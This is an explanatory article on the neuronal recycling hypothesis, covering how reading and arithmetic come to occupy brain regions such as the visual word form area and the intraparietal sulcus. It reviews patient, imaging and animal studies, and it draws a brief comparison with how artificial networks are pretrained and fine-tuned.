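# Neuronal recycling and neural reuse: how brains and trained networks build new abilities on old circuits

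## The puzzle of brain areas for reading and arithmetic

Neuronal recycling is the hypothesis that when a person learns a culturally new skill, such as reading, the skill takes over a brain circuit that evolved for a similar function. The French neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed it to explain why people who can read and do arithmetic have brain regions specialised for these skills, which did not exist for nearly all of human prehistory. Neural reuse is the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson's broader theory that most brain circuits serve several functions, acquired during evolution or development.

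Both ideas address a problem of timing. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and literacy became widespread only in the past few hundred years, so Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026) argue in *The reading brain* that the circuits people read with cannot have evolved for reading. Five thousand years is 200 generations of 25 years, and in most of them very few people could read. Natural selection can change some traits in that time. Adults in dairying populations evolved the ability to digest milk within several thousand years, but that took only small changes in the regulation of a single gene. A new cortical area for letters would presumably take much more, and readers would have had to leave more descendants than non-readers for a long time in every population whose children now learn to read at school, which did not happen. Yet people who can read have a brain region that responds more to written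 words than to other images, and it is in roughly the same place in each reader.

### Dejerine's patient

The first good evidence that reading depends on a particular part of the brain came from a stroke. In October 1887 Monsieur C, a well-educated 68-year-old retired textile merchant in Paris, had several days of weakness and numbness on his right side and then found he could no longer read a single word. He still spoke and wrote as well as before, and he recognised objects and people.

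The neurologist Joseph Jules Dejerine published the case in 1892. A year earlier he had described a man with damage to the left angular gyrus, a region of the parietal lobe above and behind the ear, who could no longer read or write. Monsieur C at first lost only the ability to read, but a second stroke years later left him with marked difficulty in writing as well. *Clinicoradiological Features of Alexia Without Agraphia* (Carranza-Rentería and Swerdloff, 2024) summarises the autopsy, which showed two separate lesions in the left hemisphere. The older one was low in the occipital lobe and included part of the fusiform gyrus, a long ridge on the underside of the brain. The newer one had destroyed the angular gyrus.

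Dejerine concluded that the angular gyrus stored the visual images of letters, and that the first stroke had cut the fibres that carried visual information to it. His contemporary Carl Wernicke rejected any visual centre for words and held that people see only letters, which they convert directly into sounds. Neurologists have since kept Dejerine's observation but changed his explanation. The fibre tract he drew to the angular gyrus was purely hypothetical, according to *The cerebral anatomy of word reading* (2017). Current evidence indicates that the fibres from the occipital cortex instead run forward to a region on the underside of the brain, and that Monsieur C's first stroke interrupted this route. *Assessing higher-order visual functions* describes this region as tissue that analyses the shape of a word as the signal passes through to the language areas.

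The disorder, now called pure alexia or alexia without agraphia, is rare. One of Carranza-Rentería and Swerdloff's patients, a 77-year-old woman, could read every letter of a word but still not understand the word. Her writing was unaffected.

### The visual word form area

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, a few millimetres thick. Its ridges are called gyri and its grooves sulci. Much of the cortex contains maps. In the first visual areas, for instance, neighbouring points of the retina send their signals to neighbouring points of cortex. Further forward, on the underside of the back of the brain, is the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, where the brain recognises objects, faces, places and words. Position in the visual field still matters there, but the more striking pattern is category selectivity, meaning that a patch responds more strongly to one kind of image than to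 others. A patch selective for faces usually still gives some response to a chair.

In 2000 Cohen, Dehaene and colleagues gave the word-selective patch its present name, the visual word form area (VWFA). Its activity usually peaks near the coordinates −43, −54, −12 in a standard brain atlas (Mitchell, Fuentes-Jimenez and colleagues, 2025, *Visual Word Form Area demonstrates individual and task-agnostic consistency but inter-individual variability*). This point is about 43 millimetres left of the midline, 54 behind the atlas's reference point near the middle of the brain and 12 below it, in or beside a groove called the occipitotemporal sulcus.

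How constant is this across writing systems? Feng, Altarelli and colleagues (2020), in *A universal reading network and its modulation by writing system*, scanned 96 ten-year-olds, half of them French and half Chinese, while the children looked at words, faces and houses. Chinese characters stand for whole syllables, mostly with no part that corresponds to a single speech sound, so if the script determined the place, this comparison ought to show it. The circuits were strikingly similar. For all the children together, the word response on the underside of the brain peaked less than 7 millimetres from the usual coordinates, with faces nearer the midline and houses nearer still. No region responded more in the French children than in the Chinese. (Half the children in each country were poor readers, and in those two groups the VWFA did not reach the usual statistical threshold.)

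Bilingual readers allow a stricter test because the same brain has to process both scripts. Bai, Shi and colleagues (2011), in *Chinese and Korean Characters Engage the Same Visual Word Form Area*, found that both scripts activated the same area in 16 people who had learned both languages early. Korean script is alphabetic but arranges its letters in square blocks, so it resembles Chinese in outline but works on different principles. Rueckl, Paz-Alonso and colleagues (2015), in *Universal brain signature of proficient reading*, compared 84 skilled readers of Spanish, English, Hebrew and Chinese and found that print and speech converge on much the same network in all four languages. Their result concerns the language regions that reading feeds into, and provides less evidence about the exact position of the visual word form area.

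### What brain imaging can and cannot resolve

Most of this evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), and several later disputes arise from its limits. The scanner detects changes in the oxygen content of the blood, which follow neural activity by several seconds, rather than the firing of neurons itself. It reports these changes for small cubes of tissue called voxels. Mitchell and colleagues used voxels measuring 2.4 millimetres on each side, a common size, and a cube of cortex that big holds hundreds of thousands of neurons.

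A voxel therefore gives one number for the combined activity of many neurons. A voxel that responds to both words and faces may contain neurons that respond to both, or two separate populations side by side, and the number would be the same either way. If its response to faces falls as a child learns to read, that could also have more than one cause.

Averaging across people adds to the blur. Researchers often smooth each person's data, warp every brain to a common template and then look for what the group shares. Mitchell and colleagues tested how this affects the VWFA in 82 children and 14 adults. On each person's own cortical surface, they found a text-selective region in 70 of the children and 13 of the adults, but it disappeared in the group average. Even the best point on the template fell inside the VWFA of only about 67% of the adults and 26% of the children. Much of the territory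 was selective for text in one person and for faces in another, so the two responses cancelled out. Their paper is a preprint, but Zhan, Pallier and colleagues (2023) found the same problem with better equipment in *Does the visual word form area split in bilingual readers?* The claim of "the same patch in every reader" is therefore true to within a centimetre or so, but false at the scale of a few millimetres.

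Zhan and colleagues used a 7-tesla scanner with voxels of 1.2 millimetres, an eighth of the volume of Mitchell's, and left the data unsmoothed. At that resolution the VWFA appeared as several small patches, typically under 10 millimetres across. The 21 English-French bilinguals had on average 6.4 word-selective clusters around the left fusiform gyrus and 1.1 around the right. The areas that responded to the two languages overlapped almost completely. In 10 English-Chinese bilinguals, most patches also responded to both scripts, but some additional patches responded to Chinese and, unexpectedly, to faces. Studies at lower resolution could easily have missed these patches, which is a reason to be careful with any claim that all scripts use identical tissue.

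Researchers now commonly divide the VWFA into at least two parts, although Ghuman and colleagues consider the number of subdivisions unsettled and leave open whether there is a gradient rather than distinct areas. The posterior part, VWFA-1, seems to handle letters and fragments of words, and the part further forward, VWFA-2, whole words. According to *Early life stress, literacy and dyslexia*, VWFA-1 is linked to parietal regions that direct visual attention, and VWFA-2 to Broca's area, a frontal region for speech.

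Researchers can test the division by showing a reader two words at once. *Severe processing capacity limits for sub-lexical features of letter strings* describes an experiment in which activity in the posterior part fitted the processing of both words in parallel, while activity in the anterior part fitted one word at a time. In a newer study, *Simultaneous cortical responses to multiple written words*, researchers arranged the words differently and did not find the loss of response they had predicted from this result. They still favour a two-stage account, in which the cortex takes in fragments of both words together and then identifies the words one after the other. The division looks sound, but what each part does is less certain.

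The name "visual word form area" (VWFA) is contentious. *Functional Specialization of the Visual Word Form Area During Word Reading* notes that the region is active when people name pictures as well as when they read, and that some researchers think it links visual information to sound and meaning generally. Mitchell and colleagues tested a related concern, that the response comes from the task of reading rather than the sight of text. They had people either attend to images or ignore them and watch a coloured dot. The VWFA outlines from the two tasks matched only partly, but text drew the strongest response in both.

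fMRI is too slow to follow a word through these stages. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the faint magnetic fields that the same currents produce outside the head. Both follow activity by the millisecond, at the price of a much vaguer idea of where it arises. With EEG, Korinth and Breznitz (2014), in *Fast and Slow Readers of the Hebrew Language Show Divergence*, could place a difference between fast and slow readers at about 200 milliseconds after a word appeared. Electrodes inside the brain give both time and place, but only in patients who need them for medical reasons. According to Ghuman and colleagues, such recordings show the word selectivity of the left VWFA peaking between 200 and 250 milliseconds. Only after about 250 milliseconds does its activity distinguish words with similar spellings.

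Those electrodes can also deliver current, which lets researchers test whether a region is necessary for reading, while recording can only show that it is active. Marchive, Angelini and colleagues (2025), in *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-Temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia*, stimulated the edge of the VWFA in a 38-year-old woman with epilepsy, usually for ten seconds at a time. During stimulation she had trouble reading single words and read slowly, letter by letter, much like a patient with pure alexia. She could still write to dictation and name objects. This is a single case in a brain with epilepsy, but stimulation is far more precise than a stroke, which destroys whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied.

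### The matching case for number

Marchive and colleagues' patient could also still read three-digit numbers aloud while the current was on. Reading digits is not arithmetic, but the result fits a wider pattern in which number processing depends on other tissue. The most important region for the comparison with reading is the intraparietal sulcus, a fold in the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the head. Its activity varies with quantity and rises during calculation.

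The dates pose the same problem for arithmetic as for reading. Written numerals are about as old as writing, and the decimal place-value system that schoolchildren now learn took shape in India only in the first millennium CE. But infants and many animals can judge approximate quantity without counting, so that ability is an obvious candidate for an older function of the intraparietal sulcus. The candidate for letters is less obvious. The intraparietal sulcus is also not devoted to arithmetic alone, since part of it responded more to words than to faces or houses in the children Feng and colleagues studied.

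### Learning in brains and in artificial networks

The VWFA itself comes from schooling, whatever the genome contributes. Zhan and colleagues cite studies that followed children over time, in which the specialisation for words appeared within the first few months of school, and only for the script the child was learning. This capacity of the brain to change with experience, mainly through changes in the strength of connections between neurons, is called plasticity. Much of the argument about recycling is about the limits of plasticity.

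An artificial network also learns by changing the strength of connections, which are called weights. The network is a program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. The weights hold what the network has learned, and gradient descent is the usual way of setting them. The training program measures the network's error on some examples as a single number, the loss L. For every weight w, it then works out how L would change if w rose slightly, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers L. The new weight is w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Large networks go through a great many such steps. Pretraining is the first and broadest round of training. For a language model, it mostly means predicting the next fragment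 of text over an enormous collection of writing. Fine-tuning is a shorter round that adapts the network to a task or a way of behaving, starting from the pretrained weights instead of random ones. In that respect, a network at the start of fine-tuning resembles a six-year-old starting school, whose visual cortex already recognises faces, chairs and dogs.

How far the resemblance goes depends on two questions. The neuroscientific question is whether reading and arithmetic take over older circuits and, if so, what happens to the functions those circuits had before. The other is whether a brain learning a cultural skill is a good model for how a fine-tuned network acquires goals, meaning outcomes that the network's behaviour reliably steers towards across varied situations. People who worry about the goals of AI systems have more often used evolution as their model, arguing that training relates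 to a network's goals as natural selection relates to human ones. Clear evidence that reading takes over older circuits would not settle the second question, because reading is a skill that a person can use for almost any goal.

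## What the neuronal recycling hypothesis claims

Dehaene and Cohen (2007) give the standard statement of the hypothesis in *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps*. They make three claims, each of which could be false. These claims are more specific than "people read with old brain circuits", which hardly anyone would dispute because a reader has no other circuits to use.

### Evolved maps, a niche and a lasting imprint

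The hypothesis assumes that the cortex is already organised before a child starts school, and that part of this organisation is genetic. *From Action to Cognition* gives the example of the optic radiations, the fibres that carry signals from the eyes, which help to fix where the visual maps form. In *Putting neurons in culture*, a 2006 lecture, Dehaene describes the brain's architecture as tightly limited, with only a "fringe" of variability and plasticity. The assumption requires only that some regions start out better suited to some kinds of learning than others, not that a newborn has a finished area for faces.

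The hypothesis also claims that people can learn a cultural skill only if some existing circuit already does nearly the right job. Dehaene and Cohen call this circuit the skill's neuronal niche. They say it must be "sufficiently close to the required function and sufficiently plastic" to turn a good share of its neurons over to the new use (quoted in Kolinsky and Fernandes, 2014, *A cultural side effect*). For reading, they propose the cortex that recognises objects. According to Dehaene's lecture, its counterpart in monkeys, the inferior temporal cortex, looks suitable because its neurons respond to parts of objects, possibly including junctions of lines shaped like a T or a Y. They also respond to the same shape at different sizes and positions, much as a reader recognises a word in any size of type. These neurons can change, too. In a 1991 experiment, they learned to respond to arbitrary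 fractal patterns and to link patterns that often appeared together.

Finally, Dehaene and Cohen claim that learning never wholly erases the old organisation, so the new skill inherits that organisation's limits. Dehaene's main example is mirror symmetry. When a monkey learns to recognise an object, some of its neurons also respond to the object's mirror image. That helps with cups, which are the same whether the handle points left or right, but not with b and d. Dehaene suggests that this is why young children write their names backwards and have to unlearn the habit. He calls mirror symmetry a possible "panda's thumb" of reading, after the enlarged wrist bone that pandas use, rather clumsily, to grip bamboo. The claim is about how the circuit is organised, not what it is used for, so a patch of cortex could stop responding to faces altogether and still treat mirror images alike.

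### What the claims predict

If maps exist before learning and a skill can only go where it fits, all readers should use roughly the same tissue, whatever their script. The hypothesis would be weakened if skilled readers had their word-selective patches in quite different parts of the brain, or if practice alone could put the patch anywhere. The agreement between French and Chinese children supports the hypothesis, but it is weak evidence against rival theories, because anything that is the same in every brain, including the wiring between the visual cortex and the language areas, could bring words to the same spot.

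In *Dehaene's First Law*, Dehaene says that the difficulty of learning a new technique depends directly on the distance between the old function and the new one. When the two are nearly the same, he writes, the old circuit gives a fast, unconscious answer that we call intuition. He says in his lecture that the absolute size of a character is irrelevant in every writing system, as it is when people recognise an object. This could be tested with a script in which one mark meant "m" at five millimetres and "s" at ten, which should be very hard to read fluently. The prediction fails if children learn it as fast as any other script. Japanese comes close to this, since a small つ has a different function from a full-sized one, but readers can compare it with the characters beside it.

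It is much less clear what the old function should lose. If a piece of cortex takes on a second job, the first might be expected to suffer. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (2024) treats competition for territory between words and faces or objects as the core tenet of recycling when applied to literacy, and Ghuman and colleagues also take the hypothesis to require displacement. Ciccione and Dehaene (2026), in *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception*, call this a misunderstanding. They accept that reading competes with face recognition, but deny that every new skill has to replace something. Their example is masks, which nearly every culture makes and no other species does. People probably perceive masks with the same circuit they use for faces, which can already handle distorted ones. If children who learn to read turn out to lose nothing, that would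 count against the usual account of reading but not against the general hypothesis, so I would not include loss of the old function among the hypothesis's firm predictions.

### Are there universals of reading?

The hypothesis also implies that writing systems should vary less across cultures than they would if the brain could learn anything. Dehaene argues in his lecture that writing systems changed over the centuries until brains could learn them easily, rather than brains evolving for reading.

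The psychologist Max Coltheart (2014) questioned the scope of such claims. *The Neuronal Recycling Hypothesis for Reading and the Question of Reading Universals* splits "are there universals of reading?" into three questions: whether reading occupies the same brain region in every script, whether readers of every script go through the same mental steps, and whether the scripts themselves have features in common. A yes to one of these questions is not evidence for a yes to the others.

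The evidence that readers of different scripts use the same brain region is good, at least to within a centimetre or so, but the evidence that they use the same mental steps is weaker. Readers of Spanish can pronounce an unfamiliar word by turning its letters into sounds one at a time, and readers of Chinese mostly can't, so the steps can't be identical throughout.

ICCI's *In praise of neuroscience (for once)*, a post on a website about cognition and culture, describes two regularities that Mark Changizi and colleagues found in scripts. Across 115 writing systems, characters have about three strokes on average. The ways strokes meet, as in T, Y and L, occur with similar frequencies in all of them, and these frequencies match those in natural scenes but not those in random images. Many alphabets share an ancestor, so the scripts are not 115 independent cases. Still, the match with natural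 scenes is a specific pattern that might not have been found. The post's broader prediction, that writing systems will be partly universal and partly variable, rules out very little until someone specifies how much variation would contradict it.

Dehaene (2014), in *Reading in the Brain Revised and Extended*, replied to his critics that the evidence for deep universals in writing systems is consistent. He also argued that plasticity and constraint are compatible if learning is Bayesian. A Bayesian learner gives each possibility h a prior probability P(h) and, after seeing data d, a new probability proportional to P(d|h) × P(h). A possibility with a low prior is slow to learn, but enough data can overcome any prior above zero. This Bayesian argument is probably the best reply available, because it explains why people can master awkward scripts. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute,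 because mastering an awkward script now counts against it only if people learn the script quickly.

### How recycling differs from its neighbours

Recycling is a narrower idea than plasticity. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* (2020) reserves "recycling" for cases in which an evolved mechanism adapts to a newer cultural function, keeps some of its original function and constrains what people can easily learn. The paper leaves open whether all learning in development works this way or whether some of it replaces unused functions. If tissue with no strong earlier preference came to respond to letters, and reading showed no trace of what that tissue did before, that would be plasticity without recycling.

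The view most opposed to Dehaene and Cohen's is that the cortex starts out equipotential, meaning that any part of it could learn any job. Dehaene's lecture quotes Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski, who wrote in 1997 that developing cortex is "largely equipotential and free of domain-specific structure". The gap between the two positions has narrowed since. In *Origins of the specialization for letters and numbers in ventral occipitotemporal cortex*, Hannagan, Amedi and colleagues (2015), including Dehaene and Cohen, note that the areas for letters and written numerals are in the same places in blind people as in sighted people. Visual constraints cannot explain this, so they suggest that the connections of these areas determine where they form. But if connections alone determine location, the tissue itself could be nearly equipotential and words would still end up in one place. To tell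 the two positions apart, researchers need signs that the tissue's earlier computations affect how people read, and mirror errors are the obvious candidate.

An innate module is a circuit that natural selection shaped for one job. The recycling hypothesis allows for something like an innate module for faces or quantities but not for letters, so a letter-selective patch in adults who had never seen writing would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. The editors' overview of Dehaene (2008), in *Cerebral constraints in reading and arithmetic*, contrasts recycling with both the blank slate and fixed, innate mental organs.

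Kolinsky and Fernandes connect recycling with exaptation, a term that Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced in 1982 for traits that did not evolve for the role they now serve. Feathers are the usual example, since they probably kept dinosaurs warm before any dinosaurs flew. Recycling is similar, but exapted traits are inherited through genes, while recycling happens within one brain over weeks to years. A reader's children still have to learn to read for themselves. Anderson's theory of neural reuse covers both evolutionary and individual time scales.

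The psychologist Cecilia Heyes agrees that reading is a product of culture. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) she argues that children also acquire imitation, the understanding of other minds and even language from the people around them. She thinks genes mostly supply general equipment, such as powerful learning mechanisms and a tendency to pay attention to other people. Heyes and Dehaene could both be right about reading, because she explains how a mental mechanism passes from one generation to the next and he explains what happens in the brain of the person who acquires it. But they disagree about where the mechanism's design comes from. Heyes thinks culture can build it from general-purpose parts, while Dehaene expects an older, specialised circuit to shape it.

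### Does learning to drive count?

Ciccione and Dehaene argue that every cultural invention depends on neuronal recycling. Because each one goes beyond our evolutionary heritage, they say, it must encroach on brain areas that first had other functions. They were responding to a referee who suggested that the concept is useful only if some cultural inventions do not depend on recycling. By their standard, driving, chess and knitting all count as recycling, but walking and recognising a face do not, because they are not cultural inventions.

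This answer makes recycling true of driving by definition, before anyone has looked at a driver's brain. Researchers can still test which circuits drivers use and what limits come with them. Drivers judge distances, steer through gaps and keep track of where they are, as people on foot have always done. They seem to use the old circuits for nearly their old purpose, only faster, which would make driving more like looking at a mask than like reading. To show recycling in the narrower sense, a researcher would have to find a circuit that had become tuned to something specific to driving, in much the same place in most drivers, and a characteristic error caused by that circuit's earlier job. A cultural skill that any region could learn equally well, without such an error, would not be recycling in this sense.

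### Is "close enough" judged only afterwards?

A sceptic can object that researchers find the niche by working backwards. They see where reading activates the brain, ask what that region does in people who cannot read, and declare the two functions close. The history of the hypothesis gives this objection some support. According to Ghuman and colleagues, early versions emphasised the region's local computations, and a later version added its long-range connections. Having two standards of closeness makes it easier to find a region that meets one of them.

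The best reply is to name the old circuit before looking for it, as Ciccione and Dehaene did with scatterplots, which are no more than three centuries old. They proposed that people see the cloud of points as a single object and judge its tilt. Twenty adults with a background in science or mathematics viewed scatterplots made of triangles and diamonds in a brain scanner. In some blocks they judged whether the trend went up or down, and in others which shape was more numerous. They also saw objects such as forks and wrenches, and judged either the object's tilt or whether it belonged in a kitchen. Judging a trend engaged an area towards the back of the right hemisphere that was also involved in judging the tilt of objects.

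An error people make with graphs suggests the same thing. The usual statistical method fits a line y = a + bx by minimising the vertical distances to the points, Σ(yᵢ − a − bxᵢ)². When people place a line by eye, they come close to the principal axis of the cloud, which minimises the perpendicular distances, Σ(yᵢ − a − bxᵢ)²/(1 + b²). Dividing by 1 + b² favours steeper lines. The noise in these experiments affected only y, so the vertical method was correct and people's slopes were too steep. We would expect this error if people treated the cloud as a tilted object, but not if they were simply good at statistics.

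Ciccione and Dehaene call the support initial and tentative. Activity in the object area did not increase with skill at reading graphs, but their participants were all so proficient that a difference would have been hard to detect. Baboons and unschooled adults in Namibia can also judge the trend of a scatterplot. This fits the idea that graph reading uses an older circuit, but it also suggests that culture did not have to change that circuit much.

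For reading, the 2020 monkey study similarly tested whether the inferior temporal cortex of untrained monkeys could already support the processing of letter strings. Experiments like this could measure closeness by how well neurons' responses separate the new stimuli before any training. Testing Dehaene's law about difficulty would require this measurement for several skills, along with the time people take to learn each one.

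## Why written words settle in the same patch of cortex

Dehaene and Cohen propose that the visual word form area is on the left, further from the midline than the patches for faces and places, because the tissue there was already suited to letters. Researchers have suggested several reasons it might be suitable: it responds most strongly to whatever is at the centre of gaze, it is sensitive to how lines meet, and it is connected to the areas that handle spoken language. These reasons are compatible, but they explain different aspects of the area's location, and some have much better evidence than others.

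### The centre of gaze

People read with the fovea, the small central part of the retina where vision is sharpest, because letters are too fine to make out with the rest of it. On the underside of the brain, the outer strip of cortex responds more to images at the centre of gaze, and the inner strip responds more to the periphery. Ghuman and colleagues note that faces and words, which people look at directly, activate the outer strip, while scenes activate the inner one. Neurons at this stage of visual processing also respond to a large enough part of the visual field to combine several letters.

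This explains why words do not end up among the patches for places. But as Li, Osher and colleagues (2020) point out in *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, it does not explain why words and faces have separate patches, since people look straight at both. It also does not explain why the word patch is on the left, because both hemispheres have an outer strip.

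### Letters and natural contours

The idea about line junctions rests mainly on a match that Changizi and colleagues found between scripts and natural scenes. When one object partly hides another, their edges form a T, and the corner of a box often forms a Y. *Novel domain formation reveals proto-architecture in inferotemporal cortex* (Srihasam, Vincent and Livingstone, 2014) summarises the recycling hypothesis as the idea that reading takes over cortex that would otherwise process such junctions, which may help people separate an object from its background.

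But the match between scripts and natural scenes doesn't explain why reading settles in one particular patch of cortex. If people gradually settled on characters that human vision handles easily, scripts would resemble scenes whichever part of the visual cortex readers used. The claim about location also requires the future word patch to respond to junctions before a child can read.

Researchers in Massachusetts scanned 14 children at the age of five, when they could not read, and again at eight, when they could. They located each child's word patch in the later scan, then checked how the same tissue had responded at five. It had responded no more to letters than to photographs of faces, which have far fewer sharp junctions. The same method did detect a preference for letters in eight other children who could already read at five, so it was sensitive enough to find one. The pre-readers' tissue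 also responded equally to letters and to invented characters, but those characters were made from parts of letters, so that comparison cannot rule out a preference for junctions. The researchers did not compare straight shapes with curved ones.

People can also learn to read characters that are not made of strokes. Ghuman and colleagues describe experiments in which adults learned artificial scripts made of pictures of faces or houses. After training, the house characters changed activity in an area that overlapped with the VWFA, which shows that this word patch can come to process characters quite unlike letters. But these adults could already read ordinary writing, so their word patch had already been connecting images with sounds for years. A child learning a first script made of houses might use different tissue.

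### Monkeys that learned symbols

Srihasam, Vincent and Livingstone tested what determines the location of a new patch in animals that have no language. They trained seven male macaques, aged one to five, on three sets of 26 shapes: Helvetica letters and digits, blocky patterns like Tetris pieces, and cartoon faces. Each shape stood for a reward of 0 to 25 drops of liquid. A monkey saw two shapes on a touchscreen in its home cage and received the reward for the one it touched. Each set took six to eight months to learn.

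Before training, no region of the monkeys' brains responded differently to the symbols and the comparison images. Afterwards, every monkey had patches that responded more to the shapes it had learned. The patch for each set was in a similar place in all the monkeys, whichever set they learned first. The patch for cartoon faces was close to the existing patches for real faces, the one for letters was below it, and the one for Tetris shapes was usually lower still.

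All three sets had the same use, and the monkeys became about equally good at them, so neither function nor skill can explain the different locations, which leaves something about how the shapes look. The researchers showed three of the monkeys flickering patterns at the centre of gaze or further out to map which tissue favours each. The cartoon faces had settled in tissue that favours the centre and the Tetris shapes in tissue that favours the periphery, with the letters in between. However, the symbols were all about the same size and the monkeys moved freely while they trained, so Srihasam and colleagues doubt that position in the visual field caused the pattern.

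Curvature is a more plausible cause. Every cartoon face has several curves, about half the letters and digits have at least one, and the Tetris shapes have none. In the same monkeys, the tissue around the face patches responded more to curved patterns, and the tissue below responded more to straight ones. But there were only three sets of symbols, and an irrelevant property would put them in the right order by chance one time in six. Earlier work does support the general idea of a map of shapes. Op de Beeck, Deutsch and colleagues scanned monkeys looking at new kinds of objects and found a stable arrangement of preferences for different shapes (*A stable topography of selectivity for unfamiliar shape classes*, 2008).

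Such a map is not enough to produce a word patch. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, monkeys given the same training in adulthood did not develop one. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review from the group, concludes that the built-in architecture constrains where patches can form, but that they need experience to form. It also cites evidence that children who played a lot of Pokémon developed regions selective for the game's characters.

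Unlike the word patch in human readers, the monkeys' letter patch was not consistently on the left. Two monkeys had a patch in both hemispheres, three had it only on the right, and one had it only on the left. The experiment therefore supports a visual explanation of where letters settle in relation to faces, but it does not explain why the human word patch is on the left.

### Connections to the language areas

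In most people, language depends mainly on the left hemisphere, so the obvious explanation for the letter region being on the left is its connections to language areas. Paris Brain Institute's *Brain, reading and writing* (2014) describes a study of 75 people by Florence Bouhali and colleagues. They used diffusion imaging, which estimates the routes of nerve fibres from how water moves along them. The letter region had stronger connections with areas for understanding and producing speech, while the neighbouring region for faces had stronger connections with areas involved in emotion and social life. But anyone with a letter region can already read, so reading might have produced the difference.

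The Massachusetts researchers could avoid this problem because they also had diffusion scans of 11 of their pre-readers at age five. They estimated how strongly each small piece of the left occipitotemporal cortex was connected to the rest of the brain. They then fitted a statistical model relating these connections to the response to words at age eight in ten of the children, and used it to predict the word map of the eleventh. They repeated this with each child left out in turn. The predicted and actual maps had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with only about 0.25 when the prediction was the average word map of the other children. On average, points in the predicted word patch were 1.3 millimetres from the nearest point in the real one.

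This is the most impressive result in the work on connections because it accounts for some of the variation between individuals that blurs group averages. The tissue that would become the word patch was also more strongly connected than nearby face tissue to several left temporal and frontal regions, which probably include language areas. However, eleven children is a small sample, and five-year-olds who cannot read have still seen letters on cereal boxes and street signs for years.

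Newborns have not learned to read. Li and colleagues compared scans of 40 sleeping babies in their first week of life with scans of 40 adults. They measured functional connectivity, which is the correlation r between the activity of two regions while a person rests, and converted each correlation to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), a standard step that makes the values easier to compare statistically. In the babies, the place where the visual word form area (VWFA) usually forms had a higher average z with the language areas than face or scene regions did. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.09 to 0.18 for face regions and 0.04 to 0.14 for scene regions.

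The comparison with object regions was less clear. In adults, the word area had the stronger link to language, but in newborns the interval for the difference ran from −0.03 to 0.06, which includes zero. In an exploratory analysis, Li and colleagues considered only the tissue that probably becomes Broca's area and Wernicke's area, the two classic language regions, and found that the future word site was more strongly linked to it than the object regions were. Newborns have no word patch to locate, so the researchers laid outlines from older people over the babies' brains. Two regions can also be active together without fibres joining them directly. The researchers studied only the left hemisphere, so the results do not show whether the right hemisphere has the same pattern.

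Studies of older children complicate the result for Broca's area. *Connectivity of the Human Number Form Area Reveals Development* reports that the word area's distinctive link to Broca's area appeared at about six, when schooling normally begins, and grew until at least 20. The word area's links to language areas in the temporal and parietal lobes did not change with age. *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill* reports no link between the word area and the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area, in the first months of school. The connections to the temporal lobe are therefore more likely to exist before reading, while much of the frontal connection may result from reading.

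None of this proves that connections cause the patch to form where it does. The closest thing to a causal test is an experiment in ferrets. Researchers rerouted signals from the eyes to what would have been auditory cortex, and that cortex developed many of the properties of visual cortex. But this was a primary sensory area, a long way from the cortex that recognises words. Nobody can do the equivalent experiment in children, although researchers have simulated it in artificial networks.

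### Letters without language

If the visual system of primates already suits letters, an animal with no language should be able to learn something about spelling. In *Orthographic Processing in Baboons (Papio papio)*, Grainger, Dufau and colleagues (2012) gave six baboons free access to touchscreens. A baboon saw four letters, such as DONE or TELK, then touched one shape for a word or another for a non-word, and got dry wheat for a correct answer. In each block of 100 trials, 25 showed one new word, 25 showed words the baboon had already learned, and 50 showed non-words. Unlike the words, the non-words were rarely repeated.

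Over a month and a half, the baboons learned between 81 and 308 words each, and told them from 7,832 non-words with about 75% accuracy. They did more than memorise the words, because they were less likely to reject a new word than a new non-word the first time they saw it. They could do this because the researchers had chosen words with common pairs of letters and non-words with rarer pairs. The baboons also made more mistakes on non-words that resembled words they knew, as measured by the number of letters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. People show the same pattern of errors but make far fewer.

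Grainger and colleagues concluded that the baboons were identifying letters and their positions. That conclusion is open to doubt. *A Visual-Familiarity Account of Evidence for Orthographic Processing in Baboons (Papio papio)* simulates the way each baboon learned and attributes the results to visual familiarity. Linke, Bröker and colleagues (2017), in *Are baboons learning "orthographic" representations?*, reproduced the main effects with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a simple model of animal learning from the 1970s. In this rule, each visible feature i has an association V with an outcome, and after every trial the association changes by

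ΔVᵢ = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the actual outcome, ΣV is the prediction from all the features present, and α and β set the speed of learning. The features in Linke and colleagues' model were edge orientations, and the model had no representation of letters.

Results from pigeons strengthen the doubt. In *Columban Simulation Project 2.0*, four pigeons trained in the same way learned between 26 and 58 words and did about as well as the baboons on new ones. Pigeons' brains are very different from primates', so the baboons' success is poor evidence that the task depends on anything special in the primate visual system. *Deep Learning of Orthographic Representations in Baboons* offers some support for the original interpretation. An artificial network modelled on the primate visual pathway reproduced several effects seen in the baboons and developed codes for letters in order. But this shows only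 that such codes would work, and the baboons may not have used them.

*The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* describes recordings at 510 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques that had never been trained with letters. The four monkeys in the study passively viewed strings from the baboon experiment. The researchers then trained a linear decoder, which classifies a string as a word if a weighted sum of the activity at all the sites is high enough. It classified 76% of new strings correctly, compared with a median of 72% for the baboons and 50% for chance, and it tended to make errors on the same kinds of strings as the baboons. A decoder that used 277 sites in V4, the area that provides most of the input to the inferior temporal cortex, was only 57% accurate.

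The recordings from untrained macaques support Dehaene and Cohen's claim that the cortex for objects needs only modest changes to handle letter strings. They do much less to explain why the word patch forms in one place, because no site responded much more strongly to words than to non-words, and the sites with a weak preference did not cluster together. The useful information was spread through the tissue. In National Geographic's *Reading without understanding*, Dehaene said he expected the trained baboons to have neurons tuned to particular letter pairs, such as EN. The macaque recordings cannot test that prediction because the animals had not been trained.

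### Why b looks like d

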